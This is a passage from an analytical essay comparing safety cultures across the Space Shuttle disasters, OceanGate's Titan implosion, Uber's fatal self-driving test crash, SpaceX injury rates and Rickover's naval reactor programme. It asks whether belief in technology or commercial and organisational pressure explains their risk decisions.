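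A shared belief in spaceflight can't explain why the engineers' and managers' estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, though Feynman did ask what caused the managers' "fantastic faith in the machinery". Both groups had chosen to work on spaceflight, and nothing suggests that the engineers cared less about it. Estimates of the chance of a main engine failure also varied with people's position, and, as with reactors, the people with the most to promise gave the lowest figures. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA put the chance at 1 or 2 in 100. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, 1 in 10,000, and NASA management 1 in 100,000.

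Some of the managers were probably sincere. Silveira still thought after the accident that the true risk was about 1 in 100,000, though an official under questioning also has reasons not to admit a mistake. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to the report of the National Academies committee that audited NASA's risk management after Challenger, distinguishes "psychological" confidence, which comes from believing that one is highly competent, from "engineering" confidence, which comes from knowing how large the risk is. The committee thought NASA had been excellent at the psychological kind. Psychological confidence is a belief about one's own organization, and a group can hold it without any vision of a better society.

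### The night before Challenger

The joints between the sections of each booster relied on rubber O-rings to hold in the burning gas. The design didn't allow for any damage to the rings, but hot gas eroded them on several flights. Slides from NASA set out the reasons for continuing to fly after erosion recurred on three flights in 1984. The damage was less than the worst seen before. Calculations put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches of erosion had still sealed in a test, which left a margin of 0.005 inches.

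In January 1985 a Shuttle flew at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Gas blew past two of the primary O-rings, and heat reached a backup ring. Reviewers noted that cold made the rings harder and this kind of damage more likely, but they cleared the next flight because the erosion was within previous experience.

Feynman was particularly struck by the officials' argument to each other that the rings had a safety factor of three. Erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius, and in a test a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. He argued that this was not a safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The formula used to predict erosion was also unreliable, since some measurements were twice the predicted values.

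The forecast for the morning of 28 January 1986 was between 26 and 29°F, more than twenty degrees colder than any previous launch. On a conference call the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying. They had earlier asked for data that would have helped their case but hadn't received it. NASA had already delayed the launch five times, and its officials replied that the engineers couldn't prove the boosters' O-rings would fail. Brian Russell, a Thiokol program manager who opposed the launch, still thinks the demand was impossible to meet. "Essentially, you have to show that it's going to fail," he said in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger, lingering guilt and lessons learned*. After a long argument, Thiokol's managers gave way and approved the launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven of its crew died.

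The decision on the call depended on who had the burden of proof. Suppose everyone had agreed that the cold gave the joint a 1 in 10 chance of failing. Nobody could then have proved either that the joint would fail or that it was safe. If the contractor had to show that the vehicle was ready, the launch would wait. If the objectors had to show that the joint would fail, the launch would go ahead, even though no one would accept those odds if asked directly. Joshua Lederberg had argued in 1970 that the sponsors of an untried technology should carry the burden of proof, but that night the dissenters carried it.

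In Russell's account, NASA's people attacked the data, as managers do when they have a schedule to keep and the objection is thinly supported. Nothing in it suggests that they thought the engineers disloyal or ignorant, as offended believers might have. Roger Boisjoly, another Thiokol engineer who had opposed the launch, wrote in The Scientist's *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that there had been "inadequate rethinking of risk" since the accident.

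### Columbia

In February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing. Foam had struck Shuttles on earlier flights, and they had returned safely.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board treated the accident as largely a repeat of Challenger. Jones quotes its findings that NASA had come to use past success "as a substitute for sound engineering practices" and that barriers inside the organization had "stifled professional differences of opinion". Like Thiokol's engineers before Challenger, the engineers who worried about the foam had doubts but no proof. The board also thought that NASA had not done what the Challenger commission wanted. The agency had set up a safety office that reported to the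 administrator, but safety staff still depended for their funding on the programmes they were supposed to check, and the Shuttle's manager was responsible for safety, schedule and cost. The board asked for an independent technical authority and an independent safety organization. In *History As Cause*, it held that individuals remain accountable for what they do, but that NASA could not solve its problems just by retiring or transferring people.

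NASA already had a warning about debris from a study it commissioned in the early 1990s of the black heat-resistant tiles on the Shuttle's underside. The study attributed about a tenth of the total risk of losing a Shuttle to the tiles, and 85 per cent of that tenth to 15 per cent of them. One of the two tiles lost by then had come off after a debris strike, and the debris probably came from the tank's insulation. Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out that one NASA centre managed the tank and another the tiles, so a fault in one team's hardware could endanger the other's. The foam that struck Columbia hit the wing's edge and not the tiles, but it also came from the tank's insulation.

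### Drift or salesmanship

The commission that investigated Challenger blamed managers who had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and had not told their superiors. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the Marshall center, disputes that reading, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed it in more depth. She had expected to find misconduct under competitive pressure, but when she checked the apparent violations against NASA's rules, she found that the managers had followed the rules. For example, the commission thought they had decided to ignore a launch constraint, but NASA had formally waived it after assessing the risk. Vaughan concluded that "it was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster".

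Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* summarises Vaughan's three-part explanation. First, engineers and managers together came to accept O-ring damage as ordinary over successive flights, a process called the normalization of deviance. Second, because money was short and targets were hard to meet, everyone had learned to weigh safety against schedule as a normal part of the job. Third, information passed up the organization in forms that hid how serious the damage was. Vaughan thought that blaming middle managers suited NASA, which could replace them and carry on, and protected the top officials who set the targets.

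Jones thinks this starts the story too late, because the Shuttle's dangers were in its design. Apollo's crews sat on top of their rocket behind a solid heat shield, with an escape system. The Shuttle's crew sat beside the fuel tank, behind fragile tiles, with no way to escape or abort during launch. NASA made these choices to save weight and money, because Congress was lukewarm and the agency had to sell the Shuttle as a bargain. NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, at first promised sixty flights a year. A subordinate recalled "a feeling that we were on the razor's edge", in which a wrong word might kill the programme. With no numerical risk analysis after Apollo, nobody had to calculate how much danger these savings added. Jones argues that by the time of the launch decisions that investigators examined so closely, it was too late to redesign anything.

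Vaughan's account fits the O-rings and the foam, and Feynman found the same drift in the Shuttle's main engines, which had not caused an accident. The rule allowed NASA to run the engines' turbine blades for half as long as two sample engines had run without failing, and civil aviation regulators count a crack as a failure. When cracks appeared, officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the time at which the earliest crack had been found. They then decided that cracks were a maintenance matter and that only a broken blade counted as a failure, so by their definition no engine had failed. This is the best evidence in the record that ordinary work can wear down a safety rule without any vision of the future.

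However, the Columbia board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker support for her theory than it seems, because she contributed to the board's report. Her theory also has trouble explaining the figure of 1 in 100,000, which somebody with a rate of 1 in 40 available chose to write down, rather than arriving at it gradually. Leaving out an escape system was also a deliberate choice, made years before the first O-ring came back damaged. Jones explains both choices better, and the board listed among the causes of the accident "the original compromises that were required to gain approval for the Shuttle".

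His argument is weakest on the remedy he thinks NASA lost. When NASA settled the Shuttle's design in the early 1970s, methods for calculating accident risks were still new, and the Reactor Safety Study, which made them respectable, came out only in 1975. A study as crude as Apollo's would have given the designers another number they didn't believe. NASA did have good estimates by the time of Columbia. The analysis for the Galileo launch had a median estimate of 1 in 78, and one in 1995 gave a range from 1 in 76 to 1 in 230. Managers before Challenger had the risk wrong by a factor of a thousand or so, but by the time Columbia's crew died, NASA knew the overall risk roughly and had accepted it by continuing to fly.

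Jones's word "advocacy" also covers two different things. Fletcher's subordinate was afraid of losing the budget, and he could have feared that without any faith in spaceflight. Another retired official told Bell and Esch that some people at NASA "began to confuse desire with reality" and to set the risk at whatever seemed acceptable, which is much closer to what the theory of belief predicts. Neither man described a hope for a better world. That fits Bainbridge's view that once a movement becomes part of an institution, its early enthusiasm gets bogged down in bureaucracy. If Bainbridge is right, the Shuttle's worst risk estimates came from a period when utopian hope was weaker and the agency's need to justify itself was stronger.

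It is harder to blame belief for Apollo's failures, because the programme was careless and then careful within a few years. In January 1967 three astronauts died in a capsule fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and fires in pure oxygen had killed people before. Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, had dismissed the worry, saying that there would be no fire without a spark unless the astronauts brought cigarettes aboard. The astronaut Frank Borman admitted that "none of us gave any serious consideration" to the possibility of a fire.

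Afterwards NASA and its contractors rebuilt the capsule with fewer flammable materials. The manufacturer told a U.S. Senate hearing that the new hatch would open outwards in less than five seconds. Anyone could now challenge a design at any time, and engineers were supposed to raise anything they didn't fully understand. The people were mostly the same, as were the goal and President Kennedy's deadline of the end of the decade, so neither belief nor schedule can explain the change. The deaths of three colleagues are the most likely cause. A large budget also helped, because it let the programme stop and rebuild without risking cancellation.

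The changes engineers made to the hatch and materials are better evidence of this care than Apollo's flight record. Apollo flew eleven crews after the fire and lost none, but at the Shuttle's rate of loss, eleven flights in a row would return safely about 85 per cent of the time. Apollo also had little time for its standards to drift. Its last Moon flight was in December 1972, less than six years after the fire, while seventeen years separated Challenger from Columbia. NASA reacted strongly to Challenger too. A review of critical parts raised the number on the list from 2,369 to 4,686, and the agency brought back numerical risk analysis.

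## Companies that treated outside safety checks as a brake on innovation

Willard Libby, the AEC commissioner, feared that regulation would kill nuclear power at birth, and founders of private companies have since made the same complaint about rules that applied to their own machines. OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible that no outside body had certified. Uber tested self-driving cars on public roads, and SpaceX builds rockets that its founder hopes will carry settlers to Mars. Government investigators have examined fatal accidents involving OceanGate and Uber. The information about SpaceX comes mainly from journalists, employees and official injury records, so it is weaker evidence of motives.

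### Why Titan had no certificate

OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who had co-founded the company in 2009. Rush had studied aerospace engineering and had wanted to be an astronaut. Perrottet (2019), in *A Deep Dive Into the Plans to Take Tourists to the 'Titanic'*, thought that Rush could sound as if he had found a semi-religious calling, and quoted him as wanting "to change the way humanity regards the deep ocean". Rush also spoke bluntly about the oil, gas and minerals that might lie there. His hopes were more modest than Edward Teller's plans to reshape the earth, as he promised access to the sea and perhaps new medicines, but not a new society.

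Deep-diving submersibles usually carry people in a metal sphere, which resists pressure well but has room for at most three. Rush wanted to carry five in a craft light enough for small, cheap ships to launch, so he chose a carbon-fibre cylinder, which the company glued to titanium ends.

Most ship operators have their vessels "classed", meaning that an independent society such as the American Bureau of Shipping checks the design and construction against published standards. OceanGate's *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019) explained why the company had not done this. It said that approving a new design could take years, and that educating outsiders about every innovation before testing it was "anathema to rapid innovation". It also argued that SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic relied on their own experts, and that most accidents at sea came from operators' mistakes, which classing did not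 address. The company accepted that the standards had some value, and described a surveyor's inspection of a test dive as an interim step towards classification.

OceanGate's most reasonable argument was that operators cause most accidents, but mechanical failures make up a small share of the accident record partly because of the checks that the company wanted to skip. Suppose that a classed fleet has ten accidents, nine caused by operators and one by a failed hull. If unchecked hulls fail twenty times as often, an unclassed fleet of the same size will have nine accidents from operator mistakes and twenty from failed hulls.

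Patrick Lahey, who builds submersibles, told Congress that Titan could not have obtained class certification, because carbon fibre that degrades in normal use is unacceptable for a hull that keeps out the sea. Lahey had a commercial interest in more conventional designs. But if he is right, the company had a strong practical reason to avoid the check, whatever it thought about innovation.

### What OceanGate knew about the hull

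Instead of having its submersible classed, OceanGate relied on sensors that listened for cracking and measured how far the hull bent. The company wrote that this system would reveal a compromised hull "well before situations become life-threatening". An engineer from the University of Washington, whose laboratory had worked with OceanGate, later testified that the data could help someone decide between dives whether to inspect or retire the hull. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) states that the system was not meant to predict a sudden failure during a dive. In the archived data from dives 75 to 83, three of the eight acoustic sensors had recorded nothing.

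In July 2022, people aboard Titan heard a loud bang as it neared the surface at the end of its eightieth dive. A sound hull should bend by about the same amount at a given depth on every dive, but Titan's bent differently on dives after the bang. OceanGate missed the change because it plotted strain against time; a plot against depth would have shown it. The hull had also become noisier in 2022 after falling quiet the year before, exactly the pattern Rush had told people would be a warning. The dives continued, as Shuttle flights had after O-rings came back damaged, although here the evidence was a sudden change rather than a slow drift.

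The company also advertised a "detailed, quantified risk assessment" of 25 factors before each dive. Its safety manual had a scoring system under which three "strikes" would cancel a dive. The Coast Guard found no dive cancelled this way and no record of how the company calculated the scores. Employees left the assessment to Rush.

The hull that imploded was Titan's second. It had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it carried passengers towards the Titanic wreck at 3,840 metres. By the 2023 season it had reached the wreck's depth 13 times. Thirteen safe dives show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of failure was below about one in five per dive, and even that assumes the hull did not wear out.

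Passengers could not have learned the hull's dive record from what OceanGate told them. The waiver they signed mentioned death nine times and admitted that no regulator had certified the submersible. But it gave the submersible's total as fewer than 90 dives, when the hull they would travel in had made 35. The other dives used the first hull, which OceanGate had scrapped after finding a crack.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reached similar conclusions about the engineering. It attributed the implosion to an engineering process that "failed to establish the actual strength and durability" of the hull, according to Fox News' *US Coast Guard releases underwater video footage of Titan submersible wreckage*. Layers of the carbon fibre had separated, and the weakened structure buckled. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion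 of Submersible Titan* (2025) also faulted the company's analysis of its sensor data, as well as inadequate American regulations and voluntary guidance for such vessels.

### The people who objected

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first Titan as the engineers prepared to hand it over to his team. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a report listing 26 items that needed correction or attention and advised against using the vessel until the company fixed or addressed them. The next day Rush and three other staff met him for two hours, and Rush recorded the conversation.

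According to the transcript excerpts in BBC News' *Boss of Titan sub firm said*, Rush told Lochridge, "I think this is one of the safest things I will ever do". He added that he could find fifty reasons why "we have to call it off and we fail as a company", and that nobody would die under his watch. Rush conceded that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his caution, but said their approaches were now "fundamentally opposite". He also said he would not force people with opposite views to join his "religion". He was probably speaking figuratively, but the word turned a dispute about testing a hull into a question of whether Lochridge shared his beliefs. OceanGate fired Lochridge four days after the meeting.

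Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, that OceanGate had retaliated against him. OceanGate sued him. OSHA's investigator had a backlog and never began the investigation. He emailed the Coast Guard to alert it, but the message did not reach the intended officer. Lochridge withdrew the complaint that December, worn down by the legal fight. The Coast Guard's investigators thought early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its Titanic plans.

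After a conference in February 2018, more than twenty other submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow established practice and warning that the company's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. The Marine Technology Society's submersibles committee had drafted the letter, but the society's board decided that sending it would break the society's rules. A draft reached Rush anyway. He phoned the committee's chairman to say he was leaving the association. The chairman replied that Rush couldn't leave, because he had never paid to join and because he belonged to a community with responsibilities to everyone in it.

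Rob McCallum, who runs an ocean expedition company, also pressed Rush to have Titan certified. Rush answered that he was tired of industry figures who "use a safety argument to stop innovation", according to Fortune (2023). McCallum said the exchange ended after OceanGate's lawyers threatened legal action. In his reply, Rush questioned the objectors' motives, as theory predicts a believer would. Some objectors did compete with him, but those on his own staff did not.

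Tony Nissen, OceanGate's engineering director, refused to approve the 2019 trips to the Titanic because the hull was flexing too much. Rush ordered more test dives, and in May a pilot found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate told customers that the trips were off because the support ship had withdrawn, and did not mention the crack. It fired Nissen in July. His refusal shows that someone with the authority to withhold a signature could stop Rush. In 2023 the company had no engineering director, and the Coast Guard thought Rush had left the post vacant partly to remove that obstacle.

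After a contractor raised concerns in 2022, including passengers' reports of the loud bang, an OceanGate director told her that she had a bad attitude and lacked "an explorer mindset". The company sent her home before her contract ended. Of the recorded responses to dissent at OceanGate, this one best fits techno-utopian belief, because the director treated her as unsuited to the enterprise and ignored what she had said about the vessel.

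### OceanGate's quarrel with regulators

OceanGate initially accepted outside oversight. Its first submersible, Antipodes, was classed by an independent society, and the Coast Guard allowed the company to use it for research. But American rules require a certificate for a submersible that carries even one paying passenger, and the Coast Guard certifies such vessels only to 150 feet, roughly the limit for a rescue by scuba divers. A submersible built for deep-sea tourism could not get this certificate, however good its hull was.

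Rush told Perrottet that the industry was "obscenely safe, because they have all these regulations," and that it had neither innovated nor grown for the same reason. He treated 35 years without an injury as evidence of too much regulation, but one would expect the same record if the regulations worked.

Research vessels face much lighter rules, so OceanGate called its paying passengers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists", and some of their payments went through a non-profit foundation. Local Coast Guard offices disagreed about whether this was acceptable. OceanGate made no applications for Titan. In 2017 an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that the planned trips would be illegal. Rush answered that he would register the vessel in the Bahamas and dive in international waters, and that if the Coast Guard ever became a problem he would "buy a congressman".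 When the Bahamian authorities said they required a classed vessel, the company dropped the matter and did not register Titan anywhere.

The Coast Guard also criticised itself. It had not updated its main guidance on submersibles since 1993 and had no office with expertise in them, and international law set no binding standards for craft this small. Rush was therefore right that the rules fitted his project badly, but he could still have had the hull tested and classed, because the rules on passengers did not affect that.

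### Belief and money at OceanGate

Lochridge told the inquiry that "the whole idea behind the company was to make money" (LBC's *Key employee who called the Titan unsafe*). When Nissen was asked whether there had been pressure to get Titan into the water, he answered "100%" (LBC's *Titan engineer 'felt pressure to get submersible ready for wreck dive'*). Seats cost $250,000 by 2022, and OceanGate spent customers' payments as they arrived, so it could not easily refund them. Rush advanced the company $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023, and the company asked employees to go without pay for a while. For the 2023 season it hired a cheaper support ship that had to tow Titan through the open Atlantic, where engineers could hardly inspect it.

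Money pressures explain most, but not all, of these shortcuts. OceanGate left Titan outdoors through much of a Newfoundland winter and did not accept an offer of a protective cover for $1,750, less than a hundredth of one passenger's fare. A company trying only to save money would have had good reason to protect its only hull. Either nobody was paying attention or nobody thought the hull needed protection, and the Coast Guard did find that Rush was overconfident about the hull.

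Rush's decision to pilot the submersible himself is the best evidence that he believed it was safe. But he mainly trusted his own engineering, and someone can trust a machine without expecting it to transform society. His hostility to oversight also grew after regulators had blocked paid trips, which suggests that commerce came first. The evidence that he acted from belief is therefore strong for his confidence in the hull, moderate for his treatment of objectors and weak for his original decision to avoid regulation.

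Rush told a technology conference in 2022, "If you're not breaking things, you're not innovating" (IMarEST's *Titan tragedy investigation set to change industry*). Wildavsky's defence of trial and error depends on people learning from their errors, but OceanGate kept poor records of its errors. Its maintenance log mentioned 12 incident reports, and the company could not produce any of them for investigators.

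The Seasteading Institute has a larger vision than Rush's, to found new communities on the ocean, but it supports certification. It wrote after the accident that OceanGate may have made the mistakes that the institute's own project to develop classification rules was meant to avoid (The Seasteading Institute's *Titanic Submarine Catastrophic Implosion*).

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) presents the first full federal investigation of a pedestrian's death in such a test.

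The car's sensors picked up Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, but the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off emergency braking while the computer was driving, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and relied on the operator to step in (KQED). This concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard at shadows can cause collisions behind it. Uber said it had disabled Volvo's own automatic braking because that system was designed for a human driver and was incompatible with Uber's software. It admitted underestimating how hard the operators' job was (Streetsblog USA).

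Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system working, and the car avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). As a hypothetical example, suppose that Uber's software mishandles one pedestrian in 100, an attentive operator misses one in 20 of those failures, and Volvo's braking fails in 3 of 20 cases. If the failures are independent, all three occur together about once in 13,000 encounters with pedestrians. Without Volvo's braking, the rate rises to one in 2,000. If the operator is also distracted and misses half of the software's failures, it rises to one in 200.

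The operator in Tempe was distracted and had been streaming a television programme on a phone. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it cut the number to one. Watching a machine that nearly always works is tedious, and attention drifts, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber had an ineffective safety culture before the crash (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019)). Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager. The board concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had "removed a layer of safety redundancy" (NTSB (2019)).

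Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, emailed senior colleagues to warn that the test cars were often in accidents and that some operators lacked proper training. He wanted two people in each car again. The Information, a technology news site, published his account that December. Five days is too short to judge how Uber would have treated his objection, but anyone running the programme could already have found out about the frequent minor collisions he described.

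Anthony Levandowski, an early head of Uber's self-driving unit, had more visionary beliefs than anyone at OceanGate. In 2015 he founded a church, Way of the Future, devoted to an AI he expected to become far more intelligent than people. His text messages to Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, released in a trade-secrets lawsuit, are about winning a race and finding shortcuts, and do not mention a better world.

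In December 2016 Uber started testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the required state permit, which cost $150. Levandowski publicly defended this as a matter of principle, arguing that the rule did not apply to a car with a person at the wheel. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed the company. Refusing such a cheap permit looks like an objection to oversight itself, though Uber may also have had a commercial motive. The permit would have required it to report its crashes and how often its drivers had to take over, and a company trailing its competitors would not want them to see those figures. The NTSB later cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the factors in Herzberg's death.

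Levandowski's beliefs cannot explain Uber's switch to a single operator, because the company fired him in May 2017, months before the change. The board's findings do not connect his religion with the braking decision either. The evidence points mainly to speed, cost and poor management. Uber's self-driving unit improved its safety practices after the crash without giving up its goal, much as NASA did after the Apollo fire. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Silbey's complaint about blaming the workers with the least authority applies to this outcome, although the NTSB also examined the company's management.

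### SpaceX and the injuries on the way to Mars

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to make it possible to live on other planets. A Space.com article about his reasons is titled *'Eventually, all life on Earth will be destroyed by the sun'*. Almost any present harm looks small compared with that danger.

In November 2023 Reuters reported at least 600 previously undisclosed injuries at SpaceX since 2014, including crushed limbs, amputations and serious head wounds. One worker died in 2014 when wind blew him off a trailer as he held down a load of insulation with his own weight. Several current and former employees blamed a rush to meet deadlines. Tom Moline, a former engineer dismissed after taking part in a workplace complaint, said that the aim of reaching Mars quickly and saving humanity ran through the whole company, and that the company used it to justify setting aside anything in its way,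 including workers' safety. SpaceX did not answer Reuters's questions.

Moline had a grievance, but he was describing the company's reasoning as an insider. Other employees recalled that Musk discouraged bright yellow safety colours because he disliked them. Avoiding them saved almost nothing, and because the reason was Musk's taste, it is not evidence of utopian belief.

According to the injury figures that companies must report to OSHA, SpaceX's site near Brownsville, Texas, now called Starbase, had 4.8 injuries per 100 workers in 2022, six times the average of 0.8 for makers of missiles and space vehicles. The rate rose to 5.9 in 2023. TechCrunch's July 2025 analysis of the 2024 records put it at about 4.3, still roughly six times the average for comparable companies.

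The comparison with other makers of space vehicles is somewhat unfair to SpaceX, because most of them assemble small numbers of vehicles in clean, finished plants, while Starbase was a building site as well as a factory. Still, its injury rate was well above the 2022 rates for both American construction, at about 2.4 injuries per 100 workers, and manufacturing as a whole, at 3.2. Haste, inexperienced staff or the difficulty of the work could explain the higher rate, and injury statistics alone are not enough to separate these causes.

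Musk has linked outside oversight to Mars more explicitly than Rush linked it to the deep sea. In December 2020 SpaceX launched a prototype of its Starship rocket after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, had refused to waive a limit on the risk to the public. The rocket exploded on landing and hurt nobody. The agency then held up the next test. The delay cost SpaceX money, but Musk argued on Twitter that under the agency's rules "humanity will never get to Mars".

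SpaceX's defenders answer that the company breaks rockets on purpose. Engineers who try to predict every failure on paper may need years of analysis and will still miss some, as NASA and the AEC did, whereas launching a cheap prototype without a crew reveals failures in minutes. SpaceX's first three rockets failed to reach orbit before the fourth succeeded in 2008, and the company then lost many boosters while learning to land them. Failures of its main rocket, the Falcon 9, destroyed a cargo in flight in 2015 and another on the launch pad in 2016. The Falcon 9 later completed more than 300 launches in a row before a failure in July 2024. A run of 300 successes shows with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of failure was below about one in 100 per launch, while the Shuttle, which carried crews from its first flight, lost one mission in 68.

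The launch record is a strong defence of the method, and it meets Wildavsky's condition that errors should be small enough to survive. But flying without a crew does not protect the workers at Starbase, who are present either way. Uncrewed tests can also put outsiders at risk. In January 2025 a Starship broke up after launch and dropped debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to divert.

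NASA, which was paying SpaceX to fly astronauts, reviewed the company's Falcon 9 rocket and Dragon capsule for years before it certified them in November 2020 to carry crews. That review was under way in February 2019, when OceanGate cited SpaceX as a company that relied on its own experts instead of outsiders.

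## Programmes with the same vision and different safety records

Belief in a technology is not enough to make people careless. Apollo's engineers became much more careful without losing their enthusiasm, but only after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The US Navy's reactor programme was strict from its early years, and the biologists who first learned to splice genes put off some of their own experiments before anyone had been hurt. Official faith in nuclear power was at least as strong in the Soviet Union, but its reactor builders left known faults uncorrected, and one of their reactors caused the worst accident in the industry's history.

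### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, from the late 1940s until 1982, and was also responsible for Shippingport in Pennsylvania, an early civilian nuclear power station. In 1957 he told an audience of Minnesota doctors that surplus energy was the foundation of civilization, and that machines gave each American industrial worker the energy of 244 men. Bartlett read much of the speech to Congress on its fiftieth anniversary (*Peak Oil*, 2007). Rickover fits the definition of a techno-utopian only in part, because he was more worried about losing a good society than he was inclined to promise a perfect one. But his colleagues did not doubt his commitment. Atomic Insights' *Admiral Rickover's Final Testimony to Congress* reports that when a senator asked him in 1982 whether civilian reactors could be run safely, he answered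 "Absolutely, sir", though he also spoke briefly of abandoning the technology.

In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), Rickover told a House subcommittee two months after Three Mile Island that engineers must resist the human inclination "to hope that things will work out" despite evidence to the contrary. He thought the temptation was greatest for people who had spent a lot of time on a project and felt it was theirs. He had stopped work several times to redesign or rebuild equipment, and accepted the cost and delay.

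Rickover weighed the benefit against the danger when he refused to cut radiation shielding on submarines. Removing 100 tons of it from a typical submarine would have made the vessel only 2 per cent lighter and raised the crew's radiation exposure to ten times its existing level. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) recounts that the Air Force made the opposite choice for its planned nuclear-powered aircraft, where it decided to save weight by cutting the shielding and letting the crew absorb more radiation. Duncan was an official historian with close access to Rickover, so the book is better on Rickover's reasons than on his faults.

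Rickover insisted that one person should be responsible for everything, from research to repairs. He held posts in the Navy and the AEC at the same time, so he both promoted naval reactors and approved their safety. That looks much like the AEC's dual mandate, which critics blamed for many of the agency's failings. Combining the two duties can't be enough to produce carelessness, though Rickover did have to satisfy outsiders. The committee once led by Edward Teller, and its successors, reviewed his designs, and Duncan thinks nothing could have damaged the programme more than an adverse report.

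### How Naval Reactors handled disagreement

NASA sent a team to study how Naval Reactors made decisions (NASA, 2003). A technical change began with a written recommendation from one of two laboratories, which had to reach its own view without first asking headquarters what it wanted. The recommendation had to include any dissenting opinion and the reasons for not following it. An engineer at headquarters then drafted a reply and sent it to specialists in every field it affected, who had to be satisfied with both the part in their own field and the action as a whole. The admiral received a copy and could put the reply on hold. If the engineers and their section heads could not agree, the objectors wrote a dissent, and the admiral heard both sides.

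Keeping the laboratories independent made it more likely that somebody would notice a mistake. If five reviewers each had a 30 per cent chance of spotting a flaw and judged independently, at least one would spot it about 83 per cent of the time. If they all deferred to the first reviewer, the chance would stay at 30 per cent. Managers also had to question a proposal themselves when nobody objected to it.

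The section that analysed reactor safety had no veto. It advised and concurred like any other section, because Rickover and his successors wanted every engineer to feel responsible for safety. The contracts also helped, because the main contractors received a fixed fee with no bonuses and so earned nothing extra by finishing early.

The programme also collected reports of small faults. In 1991 congressional auditors read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports from its land-based reactors and found that most were about trivial events such as blown fuses. The students and NASA staff in the near-miss experiments tended to treat a lucky escape as a success, whereas Naval Reactors required its people to record such events, explain them and say how they would prevent a repeat.

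At Shippingport, Rickover posted a representative who had no other job and could shut the plant down. When he described this arrangement to electricity company executives in 1979, one disliked the idea of giving an outsider so much power. Rickover replied that his representative had used that power only twice since 1957, and an executive from the company that ran the plant agreed that the arrangement had not been a burden.

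Protection for dissenters apparently covered technical objections but not challenges to Rickover's authority. The foreword to Duncan's book, by a former submarine captain who admired Rickover, describes him as a tyrant who humiliated subordinates and job candidates. He insisted on having the final say, and people who were slow to learn this tended to lose their jobs. NASA's description is also partly Naval Reactors' own account, since a Naval Reactors official helped to write it and checked its accuracy.

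### Two standards on the same submarine

By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). That record puts the yearly chance of an accident below about one in 1,800 for each reactor, with 95 per cent confidence. If the true chance had been one in 17,000, the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for civilian plants, the Navy would have had no accidents about 72 per cent of the time. The figures rule out a sloppy programme but can't show that the Navy did better than a good civilian operator.

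The Soviet navy is a more telling comparison, because it also put reactors into submarines and was racing the American navy. Eight of the crew of the submarine K-19 died of radiation exposure within weeks of a cooling failure in 1961. Nine men died after a reactor accident on K-27 in 1968, and ten died in 1985 when a reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok. Both navies had military discipline and a national rival, so those can't explain the American safety record.

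Rickover's authority over the American submarine Thresher covered only the reactor and its supporting systems. The Navy planned it in 1957 to dive deeper than any earlier nuclear submarine, using a strong new steel. Rickover's engineers worried that the Navy would be building several similar submarines before the first had been to sea. At a meeting in January 1959, Captain Eugene Wilkinson, who had commanded a nuclear submarine, said it would be far better to build more of the existing type while learning from the Thresher. He accepted the risks for an experimental ship, and other officers answered that the Thresher was "developmental".

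Within a year, shipyards reported that welds in the new steel had cracked days or months after passing inspection. At the Mare Island yard in California, Rickover had workers replace every weld in the hull section around one submarine's reactor, although they had to dismantle part of the reactor plant to reach them. On the rest of the hull, the yard checked a sample of the welds and repaired only the bad ones it found. The steel, the workforce and the enthusiasm for nuclear submarines were the same throughout, but Rickover could enforce his standard only around the reactor.

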